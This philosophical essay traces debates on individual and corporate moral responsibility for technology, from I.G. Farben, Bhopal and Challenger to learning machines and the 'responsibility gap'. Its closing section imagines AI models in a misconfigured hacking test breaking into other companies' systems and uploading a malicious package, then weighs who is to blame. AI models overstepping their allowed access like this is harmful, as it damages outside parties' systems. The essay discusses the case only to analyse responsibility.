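The historian Gottfried Plumpe held that the managers could not have kept forced labour out of the company and had little say even in basic economic decisions. If that is right, it is hard to see what they were responsible for. To find out, Kyora turned to *Die Schuldfrage* (1946), in which the philosopher Karl Jaspers discussed the guilt of Germans for Nazi crimes. Jaspers distinguished four kinds:

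- Criminal guilt comes from breaking laws, and a court may punish it.
- Political guilt falls on citizens for what their statesmen do, and obliges them to contribute to reparations.
- Moral guilt concerns what someone did as an individual, including the many small acts of carelessness and compliance that allow great crimes to happen.
- Metaphysical guilt arises because everyone could always have done more to prevent the crimes.

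Kyora mainly uses the distinction between criminal guilt and moral guilt, the weaker of the two. The managers were clearly morally guilty, because they served the regime with a good conscience and judged their work only by technical and commercial standards. At Nuremberg they still described themselves as ordinary businessmen who had moved with the times.

He thinks that some of the managers went further and became accessories. In German criminal law, an accessory knowingly furthers a crime without controlling it, for instance by obtaining the weapon. A manager who willingly produced materials for a criminal war could therefore be guilty of assisting it even if he had no influence on the decision to wage it. The fact that somebody else would have taken his place would not excuse him, just as a looter who carries off the most valuable thing in a shop cannot plead that another member of the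 mob would have taken it. The managers also had more freedom than they claimed. They resisted state pressure to begin producing Buna, a synthetic rubber, until they knew that it made technical and commercial sense, so they could also have delayed for political reasons, though at some danger to themselves.

Kyora's argument strengthens Zimmerli's side of the dispute, even though Kyora was attacking him. It shows how someone with no control over a crime can share individual responsibility for it, a situation that had seemed to require a collective bearer of responsibility. But the argument depends on knowledge of the crime, and the five convicted managers knew a great deal. Kyora also makes no use of Jaspers's concept of political guilt, which falls on citizens regardless of what each of them did. That concept would have been the obvious basis for deciding who owed the forced labourers compensation.

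He concedes that punishing individuals was not enough. Friedrich Jähne, convicted at Nuremberg, became chairman of the supervisory board of Hoechst, one of I.G. Farben's successors, in 1955. Fritz ter Meer, also convicted there, took the same post at Bayer.

### Bhopal

In December 1984, water got into a tank during cleaning work at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and 27 tonnes of highly toxic methyl isocyanate escaped. Kyora gives the official death toll as 4,500. Investigators found that the staff had too little training and information, and that safety equipment had been switched off or dismantled. No single failure could have caused the disaster on its own.

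On Zimmerli's view, everyone who played a part in the chain of events is morally responsible for the deaths, including those who did the cleaning, the engineers who took safety equipment out of service and the managers who allowed it. Not having expected a disaster on this scale is no excuse. He would hold that Union Carbide, the American company behind the plant, owes damages but is not morally responsible. The controversial half of Zimmerli's claim is not needed here, because anyone who stores tonnes of a poisonous chemical knows what may happen if it escapes.

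The American philosopher John Ladd also denied that companies can be morally responsible, but he judged the individuals more mildly. Since no one's failure was sufficient by itself to cause the disaster, he thought that none of them deserved punishment or even moral blame. He thought they deserved a reprimand for showing too little care for other people's welfare. This is a very mild response to 4,500 deaths, and by the same reasoning any group could escape blame by ensuring that no single member's failure was sufficient to cause a disaster.

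Kyora replies that the managers controlled a source of danger, as a driver controls a car, and already had a duty to keep it safe. He therefore sees no need to invent a wider duty of care. German law already recognises this kind of responsibility. An owner who fails to supervise his staff can be fined if one of them commits an offence, even if he knew nothing about it, and the fine serves as a sharp reminder of his duty. Kyora accordingly holds the managers responsible for the missing safety equipment and the climate of negligence, but not for the disaster, because in the disorganised state of the plant they could not have stopped it at the time.

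That last step is a mistake, as his own comparison shows. A driver who puts off repairing her brakes and then runs over a child is responsible for the accident as well as the neglect. She could not stop in time, but she could have prevented the accident by repairing the brakes the week before. The managers at Bhopal could likewise have prevented the deaths by keeping the safety equipment in working order, so they are responsible for those deaths even if, as Kyora requires, an event must have been preventable.

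Stahl cites "Union Carbide is responsible for the accident in Bhopal" as a sentence that everybody accepts as meaningful. In his account, the company is responsible in addition to the individuals and must not relieve them of their duties. The difference this makes is clearest years later. Suppose that thirty years after the accident the courts have closed the case, all the managers of 1984 have died or retired, and a survivor asks the company why nobody repaired the equipment. For Stahl, she is putting a moral question to the right party. Zimmerli would have to direct it to today's managers, who had no part in the disaster and can answer only for how they treat her now, for example whether they open the files. They could give her much of what she wants, but not an admission that "we did this", unless "we" refers to something that outlasted the people involved.

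### Sharing responsibility without diluting it

Lenk did not want to choose between the two kinds of bearer. Over many years, he and Matthias Maring, his colleague in Karlsruhe, worked out how to divide responsibility when many people contribute to a result. In *Technikbewertung*, they ask who bears responsibility in the assessment of technology, which is hard to say in such cases.

Lenk illustrates it with a story about a village of wine-growers who wanted to thank their vicar with a barrel of wine. Each was to pour in two litres of his best. The vicar's first glass was pure water, evidently because every grower had counted on the others to supply the wine.

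Dividing liability is a reasonable way to settle compensation, and a court could charge each grower for two litres. Lenk denies that moral responsibility works this way. People can share it, each fully or in part, but they cannot divide it into percentages, and it does not shrink as more people join. Otherwise, the larger a committee, the less any member would have to answer for. Nor can anyone delegate it as they would a task. One can, however, compare people's responsibility, which grows with their power, influence and knowledge, and so with how central their position is.

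The *Challenger* disaster of 1986 could illustrate such a comparison. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, among them Roger Boisjoly, warned the day before the launch that rubber sealing rings could break in the cold. Robert Lund, a senior engineer, supported them until his superior, Jerry Mason, told him to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund gave way, the launch went ahead, and seven astronauts died. Boisjoly knew of the danger and used what little power he had to warn of it. Lund also knew of it but consented, and Mason used his authority to silence the warning. By Lenk's standard, Mason and Lund have far more to answer for than Boisjoly, and neither man's responsibility reduces the other's.

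Lenk admits that work remains to be done on how responsibility can vary with influence and yet not vanish in large groups. These two demands seem less opposed than he fears. Influence determines how one contributor's responsibility compares with another's, however many contributors there are. A grower who pours in water cheats the vicar just as much in a village of two hundred as in a village of ten.

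The rule works less well where contributors act independently and each does something harmless in itself, as with the emissions behind acid rain. For such cases, Lenk discusses a Japanese legal principle, adopted after the outbreak of Minamata disease, that requires polluters near the damage to show that their emissions did not cause it. He welcomes the deterrent but warns that being nearby does not prove that a polluter caused the damage.

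Lenk also gives companies a "secondary" moral responsibility at a higher level. He argues that they act intentionally, though only in a symbolic sense, and that their responsibility neither replaces that of their members nor reduces to it. On this view, the people who could have restored the safety equipment at Bhopal would bear the most responsibility and the untrained operator much less, while Union Carbide would also be responsible. This ranking fills the main gap in Zimmerli's account, which listed everyone in the chain without ranking them. Zimmerli could have adopted it without accepting the secondary responsibility of companies. Lenk was still writing on the subject in 2009, when *Zur Verantwortung des Ingenieurs* opened a volume that Maring edited.

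### The human being who has to answer

The Protestant theologian Gräb-Schmidt (2002) objected at a different level in *Technikethik und ihre Fundamente*, her Tübingen habilitation thesis on the ethics of Ropohl and Zimmerli. The part on Zimmerli, *Das Technikethikverständnis von Walter Christoph Zimmerli*, runs to nearly 150 pages and is followed by a chapter on the role of anthropology, the theory of what human beings are. She holds that every ethics rests on a particular understanding of humanity and its reality. In her view, an ethics of technology has to address that understanding and cannot replace it with rules for discussion or a calculation of benefits. Her own answer ends in the Christian understanding of freedom.

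The objection identifies a weakness in Zimmerli's position. The wide responsibility he assigns to individuals assumes that human beings can bear it without being crushed or ceasing to care, and he should explain why they can. But that explanation may not have to come first. A Protestant, a Buddhist and an atheist can agree that the managers at Bhopal should answer for the safety equipment, and they would probably agree on that sooner than on what a human being is.

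Zimmerli appears never to have replied in print to Stahl, Kyora or Gräb-Schmidt, but he had anticipated the worry about excessive demands. Zimmerli (1991) asked in the subtitle of *Verantwortung in der Technik-Kultur*, an article for a journal of glass technology, whether responsibility overburdens the individual.

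## From data misuse to intelligent machines

Zimmerli applied his view of individual responsibility to computers in *Who Is to Blame for Data Pollution? On Individual Moral Responsibility with Information Technology* (1986), a year before his essay on technical change. The paper appeared in *Philosophy and Technology II*, which the American philosopher Carl Mitcham edited with Alois Huning. In *Computers, Information and Ethics*, Mitcham (1995) lists it with the volume's papers on workers' rights, privacy and computer diagnosis in medicine.

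Other philosophers were already asking about the machines themselves. Mitcham's survey includes a 1985 collection with papers by John Snapper on responsibility for computer-based errors and by William Bechtel on attributing responsibility to computer systems. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum had argued in 1976 that people should not give computers certain tasks, even if computers can perform them.

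### Data pollution

Mori, Francey and Mettler write in *Data pollution* that the term first appeared in 1986, when it meant the sum of the "contaminations" or "distortions" that can result from working with data in information technology. They group this with definitions about bad data. Later authors also used the term for useless surplus data and for the harm that data do to society. Zimmerli's wording is broad enough to include some of that harm.

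Suppose a clerk at a mail-order firm mistypes a customer's date of birth. A credit agency buys the firm's records, and its program matches the customer with a stranger who has unpaid debts. Two years later, a bank refuses the customer a loan. Four people contributed to this through ordinary actions: the clerk, the programmer who wrote the matching rule, the manager who bought the records, and the bank employee who trusted them.

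This resembles the air pollution that troubled Lenk, in that many small contributions add up. But pollutants become diluted as they spread, whereas an error does not weaken when it is copied, and correcting the firm's file does not correct the agency's copy. Mori and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which an algorithm working with faulty data can produce biased decisions, which generate more faulty data for the algorithm to use. After a few rounds, it is hard to say who introduced the first error.

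On Zimmerli's 1987 account, everyone in this chain owes the customer an explanation, including the clerk, who could hardly have foreseen that the loan would be refused. The earlier subtitle supports this reading, since it places moral responsibility with individuals. But the title is a question about who is to *blame*, and blaming the clerk for the refusal would be harsh. Neither the title nor the definition establishes which individuals Zimmerli had in mind, or whether a computer could ever bear responsibility.

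### The robot and its user

Zimmerli turned to robots in 1989 with the essay *Human minds, robots, and the technician of the future*. He revised it for a conference in Dresden in 2010. The new version, *From Fiction to Science*, opens *Robotics in Germany and Japan*, edited by Funk and Irrgang (2014). He explains that the debate on robots was almost part of the philosophy of mind in 1989, and that the World Wide Web had since changed the debate.

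Zimmerli defines a robot as a mechanical instrument that displays intelligent behaviour. This definition lets him begin with Aristotle, who imagined shuttles that would weave by themselves and make slaves unnecessary. He accepts that machines can display intelligent behaviour in both language and movement, and regards the old question of whether they can think as more or less solved.

Zimmerli's main claim is that since the 1990s the relevant unit has been a network whose nodes are pairs of a human being and a machine, rather than the individual robot. A computer screen shows only changing physical states until somebody reads them as letters, and connected computers "literally do nothing" unless people are involved. He calls a whole system of people and machines, such as a car factory, a "meta-robot". If no parts arrive, an arm on an assembly line can keep making its programmed movement,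 so that the line as a whole behaves stupidly even though the arm works as designed.

Zimmerli's argument about screens proves less than he wants. A program that deletes a hospital's records does damage whether or not anybody is reading, even if people are needed to give signs meaning. Software that acts for hours without a user at the keyboard does not fit his picture of the node well, although people still built and started it.

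Zimmerli then asks how much industrial work machines could take over. He says they can design other machines and judge which software suits a given aim, so they can even check their own quality. On whether they can also set the aim, he writes that the answer is no and "has to be" no, because otherwise no decisive difference between human beings and machines would remain and philosophers would have to start again.

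This is more a decision about how to use the words "human being" than a discovery about machines. It also depends on an ambiguity. Zimmerli speaks of "nominal values" and "set values", which sound like the German engineer's *Sollwert*, the target that a controller is built to maintain. A thermostat has one, and another machine can easily set it, for instance lowering it when electricity is expensive. If Zimmerli meant targets of this kind, he was wrong. He may have meant that machines can't determine what is worth wanting, which is more plausible, but he would need an argument for it that doesn't start from the wish to keep human beings special.

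Zimmerli does not discuss responsibility in the chapter. His claim that only people set aims could support the view that only people are responsible for what machines do in pursuing them, but he does not draw that conclusion. He also denies that a robot is autonomous in the strict philosophical sense, which would be a reason to deny that it can bear responsibility, but he uses the point only to explain how machines learn. Nor does he say that a meta-robot could be responsible. He distinguishes a strong notion, on which the whole network is intelligent, from a weak one, on which it only behaves as if it were, and does not choose between them. Even the strong notion would be compatible with his earlier position, since a factory could be intelligent without being able to regret anything.

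In the volume's next chapter, Irrgang maintains more directly that robots remain instruments and never become acting subjects, however much their behaviour resembles an animal's. He holds whoever creates and builds a technical construction responsible for its design. This view is compatible with what Zimmerli wrote in 1987 but narrower, because Zimmerli's chain of events also includes the people who buy, run and repair the machine.

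### Digitalisation and the myth of AI

In his seventies Zimmerli moved on to digitalisation. *Deus Malignus* (2020), whose title recalls Descartes's deceiving demon, defines it as representing the whole world symbolically in series of binary states. The abstract of his 2019 lecture *Analog oder digital* describes a farewell to core elements of Western thought, an experiment against both Plato and Descartes. According to FRIAS's *Prof. Dr. Walter Ch. Zimmerli*, he proposed to ask during a 2022 fellowship in Freiburg whether it was also an experiment against Kant. He planned to follow Kant's four questions into epistemology, ethics and aesthetics, and left open whether a new anthropology would result.

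The ethical part of that plan could matter a good deal here. For Kant, a person is responsible because she can give herself the moral law. An experiment that refuted this idea would also remove the usual reason for holding people, rather than machines, responsible. But the proposal is only a question and includes no result.

Zimmerli's *Künstliche Intelligenz und postanaloges Menschsein* ("Artificial intelligence and post-analogue human existence", 2021) has a subtitle about the origin, development and effect of a "real myth". He continued the theme in a public lecture at the Center for Science and Thought in Bonn, where he was a visiting professor in early 2024. In the abstract, published as *Mercator Lecture for AI in the Human Context*, he traces a history of recurring hype from the "Dartmouth Conspiracy", his name for the 1956 meeting that launched the field, and from what he calls Alan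 Turing's "rehabilitation of deception". Turing had proposed to judge a machine by whether it could pass for a human being in a written conversation. Zimmerli attributes the power of the idea of artificial intelligence to its mythical character, which he explains through analogies and metaphors. A chapter with the lecture's title, *Artificial Intelligence—Hype or Myth?*, followed in 2025.

Zimmerli could easily have gone on to say that a "responsible machine" is one more metaphor, but he doesn't say so in the paper's abstract, which is about why people believe in artificial intelligence, not who is responsible for it. There is therefore little evidence of his views on machines. It gives no reason to think that he stopped seeing the individual as the bearer of moral responsibility, but it also doesn't show that he extended that view to learning machines. The comparisons that follow rest on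 his 1987 position.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias published an article on machines that keep learning after they leave the factory, in which he coined the term "responsibility gap". Manufacturers and operators are normally responsible for a machine because they can predict and control its behaviour. If a conventional lift falls, someone built, maintained or used it improperly. A machine that learns in operation changes its behaviour through experience, and if it uses a neural network, nobody wrote the resulting rules or can simply read them from the network. It may eventually cause harm that neither its manufacturer nor its operator could have predicted. Neither of them then meets the conditions for responsibility, and the machine can't be held responsible either. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concluded that society faced a gap that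 traditional concepts of responsibility could not close.

A delivery robot might learn over several months on pavements that pedestrians step aside, and then knock down a blind man who doesn't. Nobody programmed it to expect people to move. By Matthias's argument, nobody is responsible for the injury if nobody could have foreseen what the robot would learn.

In 2014 Zimmerli made both of the points that Matthias starts from. He noted that people can often explain a robot's movements afterwards even though they could not predict them, and he distinguished programming a machine from teaching it. His example was a welding arm that a worker guides by hand a few times until it repeats the movement. Unlike Matthias's machines, the arm stops learning when the worker stops teaching, but the reasoning is recognisably the same.

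Zimmerli's 1987 account leaves no responsibility gap. He had already dropped the requirement of foresight and asked only that a person had played a part in the chain of events. The engineers, the manager who sent the robot out and the official who licensed it therefore all have to answer to the blind man, whereas Matthias finds nobody responsible. The drawback, to which Kyora objected, is that people are held responsible for what they could not have known.

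That drawback is smaller here than it was for the chemists who introduced CFCs, because the makers of a learning machine designed it to act in ways they can't fully predict, and they know this before they sell it. They may not have foreseen that the robot would rely on people moving, but they could certainly have foreseen that it might learn something false about pedestrians. The size of the responsibility gap therefore depends on how specifically we describe the harm that somebody should have expected. Matthias has a good case against blaming an engineer for this particular collision as if she had planned it, but a much weaker case against asking her to answer for it.

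The European Parliament proposed a legal solution in 2017, when it asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would be liable for damage. Critics replied that responsibility presupposes reason and freedom, which robots lack. This objection rules out moral responsibility but not liability, since registered companies can already owe damages under the law. Zimmerli's separation of law and morality is compatible with an electronic person that has an insurance policy, but that status would not reduce the engineers' moral responsibility.

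### Responsibility without fault

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi 2016) comes very close to the position Zimmerli took in 1987. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information then at Oxford, sees no conceptual problem when a joint result is just the sum of individual acts that were already good or bad. Dividing the blame may be laborious, but it is clear what is being divided. He is interested in results that are good or evil although every contribution was morally neutral. In his account, the network that produces such a result can include people, programs and hybrids, such as a team that works through a software platform.

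Floridi proposes giving full responsibility by default to every agent in the network that helped cause the result, whatever the agent intended. He borrows from neural network training, in which an error at the output travels back through the layers to adjust each connection. Responsibility likewise travels back to every node, and people then change the network until it stops producing the harm. He also borrows strict liability from the law, which Zimmerli seems to have had in mind too.

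Floridi has an answer to Kyora's complaint that such a responsibility won't change anyone's behaviour. If everyone in the network knows that all of them will be held responsible, each has a reason to watch the others and to leave if the network looks dangerous. This works for firms that choose their suppliers, but poorly for the mail-order clerk, who had never heard of the credit agency.

A more important difference is that Floridi's rule allows exceptions and Zimmerli's model does not. In the delivery robot example, pedestrians politely stepped aside for months, and the robot learned that people move. Each of them did something neutral, but together they helped to cause the injury. Floridi's rule makes them responsible by default, though a pedestrian who had no way of knowing that she was training a machine would have a strong claim to an exception. Under Zimmerli's model, she still owes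 an explanation because she was in the chain, even if "I was being polite" is a perfectly good one.

The two also differ over who can bear responsibility. Floridi counts programs among the agents in the network, while Zimmerli's essay assigns moral responsibility only to human beings. In practice this may matter less than it seems, because holding a program responsible on Floridi's scheme means correcting it or switching it off, and Zimmerli had no reason to object to either. On both views, a program can't sincerely apologise to the blind man.

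### Loh's networks

Janina Loh, a German philosopher who works on robots and responsibility, starts from a relation like Zimmerli's between bearer, object and authority. She adds the person to whom the bearer owes something and the norms that determine what is owed. The minimal model makes the blind man the authority. Loh can treat him as the person to whom the duty is owed and let a court or the public judge whether somebody broke it. This is an improvement, because injured people are not always the best judges of who injured them.

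In her view, a bearer of responsibility must be able to communicate, act autonomously and judge, and she treats each ability as a matter of degree. The robots she discusses have these abilities too weakly for her to treat them as full bearers. She places them in a "responsibility network", a term she takes from the philosopher Christian Neuhäuser, in which manufacturers, programmers, owners, users and public authorities carry different kinds of responsibility. A self-driving car belongs to such a network mainly as something for which others are responsible.

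Loh therefore agrees with Zimmerli about today's robots, but her reasoning could lead her to disagree about future ones. Abilities that come in degrees can grow, and a language model that explains its own mistakes when asked already communicates better than the machines of ten years ago, though it may not understand the reproach. Zimmerli, in his claim about aims, treats the difference between people and machines as fixed.

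In late February 2026, *Der Spiegel* ran a cover story on artificial intelligence as a potential "killing machine" that speeds up military decisions and coordinates cyberattacks on its own. Kettemann and Efferenn (2026), in *Forget the "killing machine"*, answered that artificial intelligence is a question of responsibility, not apocalypse. They have a point about the language, since a sentence with the machine as its subject leaves out the officer who deployed it. But responsibility and apocalypse are not alternatives, since Jonas made the possible end of human life the reason for a new concept of responsibility.

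### A test connected to the internet

Suppose an AI company tests how well its models can break into computer systems. The testers tell the models that they are in a simulation, but somebody has misconfigured the test and connected it to the internet. The models recklessly discount evidence that their surroundings are real and break into other companies' systems, and one of them uploads a malicious package to a public software repository. The verdicts below are this report's own applications of the positions above to this case.

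In Zimmerli's 1987 view, the individuals who configured, approved and ran the tests are responsible, along with those who trained the models. They answer to the owners of the systems and to anyone the package harmed, and their belief that the test was sealed off does not excuse them. The company is at most legally liable, though Stahl and Lenk would also hold it morally responsible.

On Matthias's view, whoever misconfigured the test is responsible, because a wrong connection is an ordinary mistake that people can foresee and prevent. A responsibility gap could arise only for the models' reckless behavior, and only if nobody could have predicted it.

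Floridi would by default hold every contributing agent fully responsible, including the models, and would let individual people show why they should be exempt. Loh would look to a network in which testers, developers and the company answer for the models.
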